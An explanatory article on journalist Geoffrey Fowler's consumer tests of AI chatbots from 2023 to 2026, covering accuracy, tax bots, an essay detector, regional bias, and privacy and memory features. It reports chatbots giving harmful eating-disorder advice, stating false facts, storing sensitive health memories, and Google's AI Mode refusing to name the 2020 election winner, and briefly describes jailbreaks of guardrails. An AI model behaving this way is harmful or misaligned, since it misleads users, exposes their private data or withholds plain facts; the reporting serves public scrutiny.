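# Geoffrey A. Fowler's consumer tests of AI chatbots and their risks, 2023 to 2026

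## Who Fowler is, how he tests products and what he argues

Geoffrey A. Fowler is a technology journalist who reviews products from the consumer's point of view. From 2023 on he tested chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI that answer typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. He reported wrong answers, loss of privacy, unapproved purchases and dangerous advice to teenagers. The products changed quickly during this period. In early 2023 the novelty was the answer engine, a search tool, such as Microsoft's new Bing, that writes one answer with citations instead of listing links. Within two years companies were also selling AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, for example by operating a web browser. Each of his results therefore applies to one version of one product on one date, and is weak evidence about later versions.

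Fowler started at The Wall Street Journal in 2001, reported from Hong Kong and San Francisco, and began reviewing personal technology for the paper in 2014. He wrote The Washington Post's technology column from October 2017 until the paper laid him off on 4 February 2026, as Roush (2026) reported in *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs*. He then moved to his own newsletter on Substack. In May 2026 he announced there, in *What is AI doing to our kids?*, that he was joining the Youth AI Safety Institute as Head of Public Engagement. The Institute is part of the children's nonprofit Common Sense Media, which publishes risk assessments that rate how likely an AI product is to harm young users, and how badly.

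His degrees are mainly in anthropology, and he never took a computer science class at Harvard. He said in a 2019 Harvard Magazine profile, *Technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler*, that he was more interested in what people can do with a device than in the science inside it. He compared his job to a relationship counselor's, with technology and its users as the couple. Much of his work then was on privacy, which he investigated by experiment. When Apple advertised that what happens on an iPhone stays there, he had his own iPhone examined by a friend who had worked at the National Security Agency, and counted 5,400 data trackers receiving information from it in one week. He also went through four years of recordings that his Amazon Echo speaker had kept of him.

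One of the privacy investigations resembled his later AI tests. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, ending the federal right to abortion, Fowler pointed out that police could obtain searches and location records from Google, and Google promised to delete data. Almost a year later, he checked and found that Google was not doing this consistently, according to the entry for his columns in the Online Journalism Awards (2023).

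The Post grouped this work under the title "We the Users". Fowler credits the phrase to his colleague Chris Velazco in *The truth about covering tech at Bezos's Washington Post* (February 2026). Editor & Publisher's *The Washington Post launches 'We the Users' series* quotes Fowler's list of what users should demand: privacy, affordable internet access, choice among companies, and enough transparency to correct course when technology goes wrong. KQED's *'We the Users' Proposes Fixes for the Tech That's Failing Us* recounts that when Fowler began reporting, the worst one could say of a gadget was that it cost too much or was hard to use. By the time of the series, he was also asking whether a product worked against its owner, and he brought that question to chatbots.

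### How a column test works

Looking back in 2026, Fowler described his old position as that of "one columnist with a Best Buy receipt and 1,400 words". His hands-on tests suit those limited means, since he uses the public product as a customer would, without access to its inner workings. He gives it realistic requests, shows the output to people who know the subject, and then asks the company for comment. When the company promises a fix, he sometimes tests again.

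In his column of 4 March 2024, Fowler tested new chatbots from TurboTax and H&R Block, which sell software for filing American tax returns. He recruited two tax professionals from a wealth management firm and asked TurboTax's bot 16 questions, including where a daughter should file if she goes to college in another state. (She files there only if she earned income there.) He also tested H&R Block's bot. After seeing his results, Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, changed how its bot picked answers. When Fowler tested it again, many more answers were correct, but some were still irrelevant.

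Both companies disputed the test. They told Fowler that the chatbots do not calculate anyone's tax and should not be judged apart from the rest of the software, which checks the return by older methods. The Trusted Professional's *Tech Columnist* reported that H&R Block later said its own experts had got better answers by rephrasing the questions and by asking them during the program's guided interview. The companies' objection has some force, because a bot's error does less damage if another part of the program catches it. But H&R Block's reply also partly supports Fowler's point, because someone who does not know the rule will seldom phrase the question the way a tax expert would.

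Fowler's tests use different judges for different subjects. For The Washington Post's spring 2023 test of Bing, *Can AI chatbots replace Googling things?*, ten of the paper's journalists helped grade the sources behind the answers, and its specialists helped write the questions. The advice columnist Carolyn Hax suggested an 80-word question about feeling overwhelmed by politics, covid and family troubles. In a 2025 column that OAIMA, a trade association, excerpted for its members, the judges were three professional librarians.

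Unlike headphones, chatbots can respond differently to the same test a minute later, so the Bing testers asked every question three times. Guardrails, the rules or filters meant to stop an AI product from giving a harmful answer or taking a forbidden action, also complicate testing. A tester can make a plain request and see whether the guardrail works, or can try a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around it. A company can fairly reply that few customers write jailbreaks, but that defense does not apply when the guardrail fails on a plain request. For products that young people use, testers may also set up a teen test account, which an adult operates but registers with a teenager's age.

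Fowler called his tax results anecdotal and noted that both companies had declined to disclose their accuracy figures. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office inside the US tax authority that represents taxpayers, cited the test as an "informal review" while warning people not to rely solely on AI for tax advice. Both descriptions seem right, because sixteen questions are enough to show that customers can run into a fault without looking hard for it, but far too few to estimate how often they will.

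### The argument in four premises

Fowler made his case about AI in columns written between March 2023 and March 2024. He never set it out as a formal argument, but it can be stated as four premises and a conclusion.

**Companies sell unfinished products.** In March 2023 Snapchat had just given paying subscribers a chatbot called My AI. Fowler (2023), in *Snapchat tried to make a safe AI*, wrote that "we the users shouldn't be treated as guinea pigs", especially young users. A spokeswoman for Snap, the parent company, told him that My AI was an "experimental product" and that people should not rely on it for advice. Microsoft labelled the new Bing a "preview". Google's spokesman called its chatbot Bard "experimental" that August, and Fowler asked why, in that case, Google was not limiting access to it. This premise is the easiest of the four to accept because the evidence comes from the companies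 themselves.

Jessica Melugin, director of the Center for Technology & Innovation, defended the practice in Fox Business' *Tech experts warn Snapchat's 'My AI' major 'misstep' has 'dangers ahead'*. She argued that companies should have room to respond to problems as they appear, and even to respond badly, before anyone asks Washington to regulate. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which had run its own tests of My AI, told Fowler that Snap had to release a chatbot before its competitors did or lose to them. Either way, early customers suffer from the mistakes, which is what Fowler objects to.

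**Fowler argues that disclaimers do little to counter a chatbot's confident, personal tone.** "When a product's fine print says 'don't trust us,' you shouldn't," he wrote in March 2024. H&R Block's spokeswoman had called it prudent to put a reminder to check answers directly above the box where people type. Fowler thought the reminder shifted responsibility onto people who probably couldn't judge the answer. A year earlier, after Snapchat's My AI told him it was his "virtual friend", he observed that YouTube may hold the same information but does not try to form an emotional bond with the viewer.

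The evidence here is weaker than Fowler's phrasing suggests. In August 2023, four psychologists who saw the results of his test on eating disorders told him that patients may disregard a warning and attend only to what fits their beliefs, as he reported in *AI is acting 'pro-anorexia' and tech companies aren't stopping it*, which Gulf News reprinted. Erin Reilly of the University of California at San Francisco cited research suggesting that disclaimers on altered photographs of models do not reduce harm. She added that nobody yet had the data to settle the question for chatbots. The premise therefore rested on clinical judgment and an analogy, both reasonable, without any measurement of how chatbot users respond to warnings.

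**Users cannot tell good answers from bad.** A chatbot chooses the sources and gives a finished answer, whereas a search engine leaves that choice to the reader. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Washington Post in spring 2023 that people take a chatbot's answer as an endorsement, which they do not do with a list of links. Microsoft replied that Bing printed its citations and that it encouraged users to follow them. That helps a reader with time and some background. On tax, Fowler wrote in 2024, "you'd often need to already be a tax expert" to notice that an answer was suspect. Both tax companies offered a human adviser, but that is of limited use to someone who sees no reason to ask for one. Fowler himself, after a decade of reviewing technology, needed two tax professionals to mark the answers.

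In the August 2023 column, Fowler wrote that AI companies "may have little economic incentive" to take content about eating disorders seriously. He cited Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M, who said that social media companies had faced no meaningful consequences for failing to moderate such material. Google and Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had both promised changes after seeing his test results. When he retested their products five days later, both still produced the same kinds of output. Five days is a short time to repair a language model, though Google had promised only to remove a single response.

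The tax case is partly a counterexample. Intuit changed its product over the course of a single column. Both tax companies also guaranteed the accuracy of the final return and promised help to any customer audited because of the chatbot's advice, so an error could cost them money. Fowler gave them credit for that but warned that, without stronger laws, their fine print might still shield them from liability for bad advice. The premise holds best when the people harmed will never seek payment from the company.

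Fowler concluded that companies should test a product before the public does, and that the product should decline what it cannot do. His 2023 article on Bing proposed tuning the system to say "I don't know" more often. In August 2023 he wanted chatbots to stop giving any advice on food and weight loss until their makers could show it was safe. In 2024 he wrote, "If AI is in your product, it needs to work." At that stage he was asking companies to do the testing, but by May 2026 he wanted outsiders to do it, and he compared the Institute's planned work to car crash tests.

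Fowler has never said how well a product needs to work. "Is it perfect, no. Will it ever be, probably not," H&R Block's spokeswoman told him, and human tax preparers make mistakes too. Most products will fall somewhere between always being right and failing half the time, and "it needs to work" gives a company no number to aim at. A bot that refuses to answer too often is also useless. The Bing article was franker about this than the later columns, because its writers admitted that it was hard to know how to feel about the success rate they had found.

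### Present harms and future dangers

In August 2023, Fowler also complained that technology companies kept promoting "hypothetical future risks" of the kind seen in the Terminator films and did too little about problems in products that millions of people already used. His examples included dodgy sources, false accusations of cheating, made-up facts that defamed real people, and fake images in political campaigns.

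The usual reply is that companies can work on both kinds of danger. A company that can fund research on future systems can also correct the diet plans its chatbot writes, and some of the work overlaps, since testing a guardrail takes much the same skill whether the user is a lonely teenager or a saboteur. Fowler's present employer means to do both, by testing the products children use and the most advanced models underneath them, before and after release. His complaint still has some force, because staff time and public attention are limited, and a danger years away doesn't oblige a company to change anything it sells today. But he offered no evidence that talk about the future had caused the neglect, and the fourth premise explains the neglect without it. His complaint also doesn't show that the future dangers are unreal.

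### Independence at the Post

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owned the Washington Post throughout Fowler's years as its columnist. In a standing disclaimer on his columns, Fowler named Bezos as the owner and promised to view all technology with the same critical eye. He wrote after the layoff that nobody at the Post had ever told him he could not write about Amazon, or that Bezos was displeased. Marty Baron, the editor who hired him, used to pass on readers' praise for his columns about Amazon. Fowler also recognized that the Post, and possibly Bezos, could point to him as proof of the paper's independence. This is his own account, but his published work supports it. He attacked Amazon's Prime subscription, the misleading ads in its store, the recordings its Alexa assistant keeps and, in October 2025, its Prime Day prices.

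The Post's second tie was to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 22 April 2025 the two announced a partnership under which ChatGPT would show summaries, quotations and links from the paper's reporting (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement concerned the display of articles, whereas some earlier deals between OpenAI and publishers had explicitly covered training its models on their work, Digiday noted. From then on, Fowler was reviewing the products of his employer's business partner. Six weeks later he published a comparison of five chatbots under a headline stating that the winner was not ChatGPT. Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came first, according to the Criminal Law Library Blog's *Which AI Really Gets It?*. A paper trying to please its partner would not print that result, but one unfavourable result cannot rule out influence.

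The layoff revived the question of Bezos's role. *Jeff Bezos' mass layoffs at the Washington Post* (Bauder, 2026) reports that the Post cut a third of its staff that day and closed its sports section and several foreign bureaus. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, said this was painful but necessary to put the paper on a stronger footing. Baron blamed Bezos for driving readers away. Fowler wrote that the paper's leaders had not explained to him why they cut technology coverage so deeply, and wondered whether they still cared about showing their independence from Bezos. He did not claim that anyone had punished him for his columns, and cuts that reached nearly every department are poor evidence that he was targeted. His new post also carries a conflict of interest, because Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the Institute. Fowler says they have no say over what it publishes. The technology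 writer John Gruber (2026) wished him luck but remained sceptical of "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors".

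## Accuracy: how he measured wrong answers and ranked the chatbots

A chatbot can fail a factual test by giving a false answer, by citing a bad source for a true answer, or by answering confidently when the question has no right answer. Fowler reported all three faults. In 2023 Bing said that a living combat medic had died, and it cited sources that The Washington Post's own journalists rejected. In 2026 Fowler wrote about a study that got ChatGPT to name the laziest state in America. A single accuracy score does not distinguish between these faults. It also does not show how the many partly right answers were counted, and the headline figure in several of Fowler's tests depends on that choice.

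### Bing and the essay detector, 2023

The Bing test mainly assessed sources. Fowler and his colleagues asked it 47 hard questions and had the Post's journalists grade more than 700 of its citations. About six in ten were good, three in ten were merely acceptable, and nearly one in ten was inadequate or inaccurate. The failure rate is therefore about 10 percent, or 40 percent if the merely acceptable citations count as failures. The article used the lower figure, which seems fair for a recipe but probably not for a question about medication.

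Three Stanford researchers, Nelson F. Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, audited Bing and three rival products at about the same time, and their result looks much worse. According to Axios' *Chat-based search flunks the "show your work" test* (2023), the answers were generally fluent and useful, but roughly half contained unsupported statements or inaccurate citations. The Stanford team checked whether the cited page supported the sentence, while the Post's graders mostly asked whether the page was trustworthy, and a trustworthy page can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. The Stanford figure is also a share of answers, whereas the Post's is a share of citations. If an answer has five citations and each has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 41 percent, so a large share of Bing's answers could contain a faulty citation even though most citations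 were fine.

In *We tested a new ChatGPT-detector for teachers. It flagged an innocent student*, published by the Post on 1 April 2023, Fowler (2023) tried software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a piece of schoolwork. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism checkers, was about to release it to 2.1 million teachers. Five high school students helped him assemble 16 samples, some written by humans, some by AI and some by both. Futurism reported that the detector was wrong more than half the time, whereas Turnitin claimed 98 percent accuracy. Fowler counted six samples right, three wrong and seven partly right, which gives an error rate of 19 percent, or 63 percent if partly right results count as errors. One of the three wrong results was for an essay that a student had written herself, the end of which the software attributed to AI.

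That mistake is a false positive: the test reports something that isn't there. Turnitin put its false positive rate at 1 percent. Bruff explains in *The paradox of the false positive* that this means the software will wrongly flag about one in every hundred papers that students really wrote. The share of accusations that are false depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a school submits 1,000 essays, chatbots wrote 100 of them, and the detector catches every one. It will also flag about 9 of the 900 honest essays, so roughly 8 percent of the accusations are false. If chatbots wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the detector will flag those 10 and, at the same error rate, about 10 honest essays, so about half of the accused students are innocent.

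The errors also add up over a degree. StatsChat's *Looking for ChatGPT* (2023) assumed four assignments a course, four courses a semester and two semesters a year for three years. That comes to nearly 100 assignments and an average of one false accusation per innocent student. That average is probably misleading, because the errors may affect some students more than others, such as those who write in another language and translate the text with an app.

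One false flag in 16 samples suggests that the detector's error rate is higher than 1 percent. Even if students had written all 16 samples themselves, a detector with a 1 percent error rate would have had only about a 15 percent chance of flagging any of them. But events with a 15 percent chance happen often. The column did show that a teacher who treated a flag as grounds for an accusation, which Turnitin's website already told teachers not to do, could accuse an honest student.

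### The tax bots, 2024

Thomson Reuters' *Do not solely rely on AI tax advice, says Taxpayer Advocate* describes how two chatbots failed Fowler's question about the daughter at college. The family lives in California and the daughter will study in Arizona. H&R Block's bot said she would need to file returns in both states, which is wrong unless she earns money in Arizona. TurboTax's bot offered only general material on renters' credits, filing extensions and the definition of a full-time student.

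TurboTax's reply was useless, but a customer could see that and look elsewhere. H&R Block's was more dangerous because it looked like an answer. The published score combines the two. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reported inaccurate or irrelevant responses "up to 50 percent of the time", while a presenter on WNYC Studios' *It's Time Again* said the bots had flubbed more than half. With 16 questions, each answer is worth about six percentage points, so those two descriptions may differ by only one answer. A count of the bad answers that were plausible enough to act on would have been more useful.

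The good news, Fowler wrote in a passage quoted by The Trusted Professional, was that customers could ignore the chatbots and still do their taxes. Two years later, in a 2026 survey cited by Quartz, 46 percent of Americans said they trusted AI for tax advice and 21 percent planned to use it on that year's return. Many of them presumably had a general chatbot in mind, but Fowler's test covered only two specialist products.

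### Ranking the chatbots, 2025

By 2025 Fowler was comparing chatbots to find the best one for a given job, as well as testing whether individual products worked. In his reading test of 4 June 2025, he gave ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI and Gemini texts from literature, law, health science and politics, and experts judged their summaries and answers. This test comes closer than the Bing test to measuring comprehension alone, because the chatbots already had the documents and a poor web search couldn't cause a wrong answer.

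Claude won, and the Criminal Law Library Blog credits it with consistent accuracy across the subjects. Some responses impressed the judges, but Erickson reports in *Which AI Bot Reads Best?* that no chatbot scored above 70 percent. Performance varied a great deal by topic. Meta AI, Copilot and Gemini often oversimplified or missed major points, and one expert compared Gemini's handling of literature to a clueless book club summary. The scores by subject were more useful than the overall ranking, because someone who wanted help with a contract would learn little from Gemini's trouble with a novel.

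The librarians' test of AI search tools followed on 27 August 2025, with questions that included hard trivia and recent events. According to the summary reposted by Mesazona (2025), three volunteer librarians scored 900 answers from products including Bing Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity. In the passage OAIMA excerpted, Fowler said he wanted to find a tool that saved time without giving wrong answers. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, came first, ahead of Claude, the winner in June. The two results are compatible because reading a supplied document and finding a fact on the web are different skills, and a model that reads documents well may have a weak search tool.

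His widest comparison drew on both tests. He called it a fight club and ran dozens of challenges based on real uses of AI, such as writing breakup texts, decoding contracts, answering research questions and editing photographs. The judges included best-selling authors, reference librarians, a scientist and a Pulitzer Prize-winning photographer. This is probably the Post column headlined "ChatGPT is overrated". It must have appeared between late August 2025 and early February 2026, since the librarians were among the judges and Fowler left the paper that February.

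The column was more favorable to AI than its headline suggests. A passage quoted in a forum thread, *The AI Fight Club (Washington Post)*, shows that Fowler had come to use different chatbots for different tasks, with Claude for writing and editing. He complained that people were using the most famous product for everything. In the tax column, by contrast, he advised that people could leave the chatbots alone.

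### A question without a right answer

Weeks after the layoff, Fowler sent a newsletter headed "ChatGPT thinks your state is dumb. Or lazy. Or ugly." In its opening, preserved in Reletter's *Geoffrey Fowler's Substack*, he adds that ChatGPT "thinks the South has stupider people". The Post also ran charts and maps on the subject by Fowler and Kevin Schaul, according to FlowingData's *Regional biases and stereotypes in ChatGPT models* (2026). The data came from geographers at the University of Oxford and the University of Kentucky; Fowler did not design this test himself.

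Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze*, sent 20.3 million queries to one of the models behind ChatGPT between March and May 2025. Each query named two places and asked one of 311 questions, such as which was safer, smarter or lazier, or which had better bread. The researchers instructed the model to reply with one name only and added, "You have to pick one." They asked about every pair twice, with the order reversed. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other place both times. If the two answers differed, neither place's score changed. With 197 countries, each question took 38,612 queries, and a country's score could range from −196 to 196.

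Gizmodo's *Researchers Jailbreak ChatGPT to Find Out Which State Has the Laziest People* reports that ChatGPT ranked Mississippi as the laziest state, with the rest of the South close behind. The chatbot put most low-income countries, especially those in Africa, at the bottom for smart people. The researchers attribute these rankings to how often words occur together in the training text. If web pages keep pairing a place with a quality, the model tends to repeat the pairing without looking up any statistics. Gizmodo identified a possible source published in the Post itself, a 2015 "Couch Potato Index" that ranked southern states as the laziest.

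Fowler's verb "thinks" overstates the evidence. The researchers instructed the model to pick one, which removed the option of declining, the correct response to most of these questions. When they asked the ChatGPT website a similar question, about the best country in the world, it gave a long reply with several criteria, though the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western. Customers would rarely see the one-word verdicts on the map. The researchers fairly respond that developers build products on the interface they tested, so its output is part of how the public encounters ChatGPT, but few of those products will require the model to say which of two states is lazier.

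The study does show that the associations exist, and they could still influence answers to more ordinary questions, such as where to move or open a shop, though the researchers did not measure that. Their data gives some reason to doubt their claim that such bias is a permanent feature of the technology. About 16 percent of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, and these clustered on the most insulting questions, about ugliness and stupidity. The researchers suspect that human raters had trained the model to avoid such questions. If so, training can suppress the crudest output, even if subtler preferences remain.

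### What the scores can support

The tax test had too few questions to measure a bot's failure rate precisely. If a bot fails 8 of 16 questions, the usual 95 percent range for its true failure rate runs from about 28 to 72 percent. That range also assumes the questions were a random sample of what customers ask. Fowler chose challenging ones, which is a good way to find faults but a poor way to estimate the failure rate on everyday questions. Ranking bots requires even larger samples. A score of 70 percent on 100 questions has a margin of about nine points either way, so a lead of two or three points is very weak evidence that one bot is better than another.

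Human graders have expertise, but their taste also affects their scores. Competent tax preparers will usually agree on a question about Arizona taxes, but novelists may disagree about whether a summary caught the point of a book. A judge who knows which company's chatbot wrote an answer may also grade it more kindly or more harshly. Using three librarians reduces one eccentric grader's influence on the total. In the fight club, the judges changed with the task, which made each verdict better informed but the verdicts harder to combine.

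Answers also vary between runs. The Bing testers asked every question three times for this reason, and Fowler saw the problem again in early 2026, when ChatGPT's grades for his own health changed from one request to the next. *AI gets a D*, a larger experiment at Washington State University, tested whether ChatGPT could judge more than 700 research hypotheses true or false, asking about each one ten times. It was right 76.5 percent of the time in 2024 and 80 percent in 2025. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the 2025 result is only 60 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score. Repetition is a limited check, though. The model in the map study gave the same reply 97 percent of the time when the researchers repeated a query, but that consistency didn't make its description of Mississippi as lazy accurate.

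The rankings were the first part of Fowler's work to go out of date. He published the reading test in early June 2025, and by late August the librarians were testing ChatGPT with a new model, GPT-5. Anyone who then chose a chatbot from the June ranking was relying on a comparison that included a model OpenAI had replaced. The rankings are now mostly of historical interest, but the tests have aged better because anyone can put the same questions to newer models.

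### Chatbot accuracy in 2026

In June, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) described the best 2026 comparison, an audit of six commercial models. Over 14 days, the researchers asked 2,100 questions about emerging news, with web search switched on.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
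| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Fowler's 2024 result, that chatbots fail about half the time, is out of date for questions like these. The tests were different, so the gap between 50 and 95 percent isn't an exact measure of progress, but early chatbots were notoriously bad at recent news and most of these models handled it well.

His advice to choose a chatbot by task has held up, since Claude led his reading test in 2025 but placed fourth here. The table also shows a weakness in ranking by brand, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini both come from OpenAI and are 16 points apart. The map of lazy states came from GPT-4o mini. The geographers chose it because it was cheap, after finding that it differed from the larger GPT-4o in only 3 percent of choices on one sample question. That check is reassuring about 2025, but it doesn't show how the stronger models of 2026 would rank Mississippi.

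The audit also supports Fowler's habit of asking questions the way a customer would. Chatbots were less accurate when a question was imperfect, as real users' questions often are. H&R Block pointed to the same weakness in 2024 when it defended itself by saying that its own experts got better answers by rephrasing. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 91.3 percent on news from the United States and Canada and 79.3 percent on news in Hindi, where every model did worst. Fowler tested in English for American readers, so his scores probably overstated the accuracy that users in much of the world were getting.

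Bad sourcing has been more persistent than false answers. Journalists from public broadcasters including the BBC and NPR evaluated ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 2025. DW, the German international broadcaster, reported that 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent contained major factual errors. The Bing testers' decision to grade citations separately now seems more useful, because as false answers become rarer, readers have less reason to open the links and are more likely to miss a weak source.

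Google's AI Mode won the librarians' test in August 2025, but in July 2026 Fowler's new employer, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for children. The Institute gave the same rating to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Both were rated this way partly because they were not accurate enough. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* that the Institute ran more than 2,600 searches and analyzed more than 2,100 AI responses. Agarwal (2026) writes in *Google's AI search just failed a major kids' safety test* that the two Google features often disagreed with each other. Google replied that the report had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries", in a statement quoted by McNeal (2026) in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*.

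The result rests on thousands of searches, so nobody can dismiss it as anecdotal, as Fowler did his own tax test. But Google objects to how the testers chose their questions, and a large sample doesn't answer that. The same limitation applies to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026), which draws on more than 4,000 prompts. The Institute could answer the objection by taking its questions from children's real searches, or by publishing the full list so that others could judge how contrived the questions are.

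AI Mode later developed the opposite fault to the one on the map. In October 2026 it refused to tell American users who had won the 2020 presidential election. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, collected reports that it answered correctly for people connecting through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada, and that Google's separate Gemini app named Joe Biden. Google called the refusal a technical gap. In his 2023 article, Fowler wanted chatbots to admit ignorance more often, which would be right for a question about the laziest state. But the 2020 election has a certified winner, so refusing to name him is a wrong answer, and a test that counts only false statements would miss it.

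## Personal data and account access: what users hand over and what they get back

Fowler's accuracy tests required only a question from the user. Many AI products also request personal data or account access, and he tested what happens when users agree. A company may train its models on what people write, say or post. A product may store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Users may also let an agent act in their name, using their passwords and payment cards.

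Some of these permissions are easier to take back than others. A user can delete a remembered fact or cut off an agent's access to an account, although the agent may already have spent money. Removing a photograph from a model that has already trained on it is much harder, so the user has to decide whether to allow that use before training begins.

### Training on personal data

*AI trains on your Gmail and Instagram* (Fowler, September 2023) listed what the large technology companies were using to train AI and whether customers could refuse.

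| Product in September 2023 | Training material | Could the user refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's Smart Compose | Responses to suggested wording | Yes, in settings |
| Google's experimental writing tools | What the user typed | Not while using the tools |
| Google Assistant | Text and voice conversations | Yes, in settings |
| Google's Bard | Conversations, some read by human reviewers | Partly: users could delete their history, but Google kept chats for up to 72 hours |
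| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Conversations | No |
| Facebook and Instagram | Public photos and videos | Only by making posts private |

According to the headline, readers couldn't do much about companies training AI on their data. That was too strong for Smart Compose and Google Assistant, but about right for Bing. A setting also protects only the people who know it exists, and Google had left Smart Compose training on by default in the United States. Fowler made a better argument about consent, which was that someone who posted a vacation photo in 2009 could not have foreseen that Meta would use it to teach software to make art. He also asked Google how often its AI leaked personal information. Google said it believed the problem was "very limited" but, like the tax companies a few months later, gave no figure.

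The version of Fowler's column that beSpacific excerpted says Gmail takes in people's words to find patterns in them, while another version describes a narrower analysis of how people respond to suggested phrases. Google told Fowler that private Gmail had not gone into the models behind Bard. After he pressed the point, it added that it would not train its generative models on people's messages to friends and family. PolitiFact reported that by November 2025 an Instagram post with more than 146,000 likes was claiming that Google had given its AI access to every email and attachment. That claim went well beyond what Fowler had found. It's easy to confuse software that reads an email to summarize it with a company that trains a model on it.

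Meta has since confirmed more of what Fowler reported. Its global privacy director told Australian legislators that the company trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, according to GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data*. Meta says it excludes private posts, and Europeans can opt out. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, told PolitiFact that Americans have no standardized legal right to opt out. A Meta spokesperson said the company might still use people's old public posts after they delete their accounts.

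In The Washington Post's *Alexa has been eavesdropping on you this whole time* (2019), Fowler complained that Amazon kept whatever its Alexa assistant recorded after hearing the wake word. In September 2023 Amazon acknowledged that it trained Alexa's AI on customers' requests, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that this was not a new policy. Amazon later removed an option that let customers keep their voice recordings out of its cloud, which prompted Washington University in St. Louis to publish an expert's advice on smart speakers. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* assures customers that, by default, the device sends no audio until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. This addresses the fear of constant recording, but not Fowler's complaint that Amazon keeps what Alexa records after the wake word.

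### What a product remembers

Meta released a separate app for its chatbot in spring 2025. As a test, Fowler (2025) discussed sensitive subjects with it and then opened the "Memory file" it had built about him. The file wrongly listed his interests as natural fertility techniques, divorce, child custody, a payday loan and the laws on tax evasion. Similarly, when Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology mentioned baby bottles, the chatbot inferred that she was a parent.

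Meta told Fowler that it tried to keep sensitive topics out of the file, but in his test it failed to do so. Deleting the entries was not enough, because Meta AI could still draw on the original conversation in his history. He had to find and delete that conversation too, or use a setting that erased everything. ChatGPT already offered a temporary mode that kept a chat out of the history and a setting to stop training on conversations. Meta's app had neither. Its spokesman said the company provided "transparency and control throughout", which was true of deleting information but not of deciding what to save.

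In return, users got personalization. The app could describe Fowler in three emojis because it drew on years of information from Facebook and Instagram. Meta could also profit from this information. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just told investors that he saw a large opportunity to show ads or product recommendations in the app. Fowler warned that users would then not know whether the chatbot was recommending a restaurant because they would like it or because the restaurant had paid. Fortune (2025) reported that by October, Meta was moving to target ads using people's conversations with its AI. Meanwhile, 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* had drawn attention to the app's Discover tab, where strangers could read users' conversations.

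OpenAI's Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, could collect far more, because people do much of their reading, shopping and correspondence in a browser. Fowler reviewed it the week it was released, in The Washington Post's *ChatGPT just came out with its own web browser* (2025). If users agreed during setup, OpenAI's servers summarized the pages they visited, and Atlas kept "facts and insights" from them. Users could then ask Atlas to reopen the pages of Halloween decorations they had viewed the week before, without having to remember which shops sold them. In Google's Chrome, the Gemini chatbot could not store memories of what was on a page.

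OpenAI had designed its Atlas browser not to remember medical records, passwords or financial information. Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tested it and found that it had stored a real doctor's name and memories about registering for "sexual and reproductive health services via Planned Parenthood Direct". Prosecutors have used such searches against people in states that restrict abortion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025). Fowler, who had already caught Google failing to delete location records as it had promised, asked OpenAI whether governments could demand people's browsing memories. The company did not immediately answer.

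OpenAI later told Axios that it had improved its systems and that Atlas was not intended to remember details of a user's medical care. Cohen's result shows that the filter could fail on the kind of page where failure does the most harm. The filter may have missed the page because it looked for medical records and the user was only signing up for care, though most users would consider both private.

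OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* gives more specific terms as of mid-2026. Memories remain optional. OpenAI deletes a page's contents as soon as it has summarized them and deletes the summaries within seven days, but that limit does not apply to the memories it makes from the summaries. Training on browsing is off by default, as it was when Fowler wrote. But if a user allows training on ChatGPT conversations, which Fowler found was the default, OpenAI may also train on the browser memories that inform those conversations, so some browsing information could be used for training even with the browsing setting off.

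Fowler compared these scattered settings to the controls of a 747, which are no help to someone who can't fly. The technologist Anil Dash told Michigan Public (2025) that OpenAI might be getting more information from users than it gives back. Dash was guessing, and Fowler thought it was too early to judge whether the browser was useful enough to justify the data it gathered.

### The cable bill and the eggs

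In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, to customers on its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that the agent would hand control to the user when a site needed a password or payment details, and would ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. In Fowler's week-long test, Operator booked a restaurant table and changed a Facebook privacy setting, but got a calendar date wrong and failed to negotiate with a live customer service representative.

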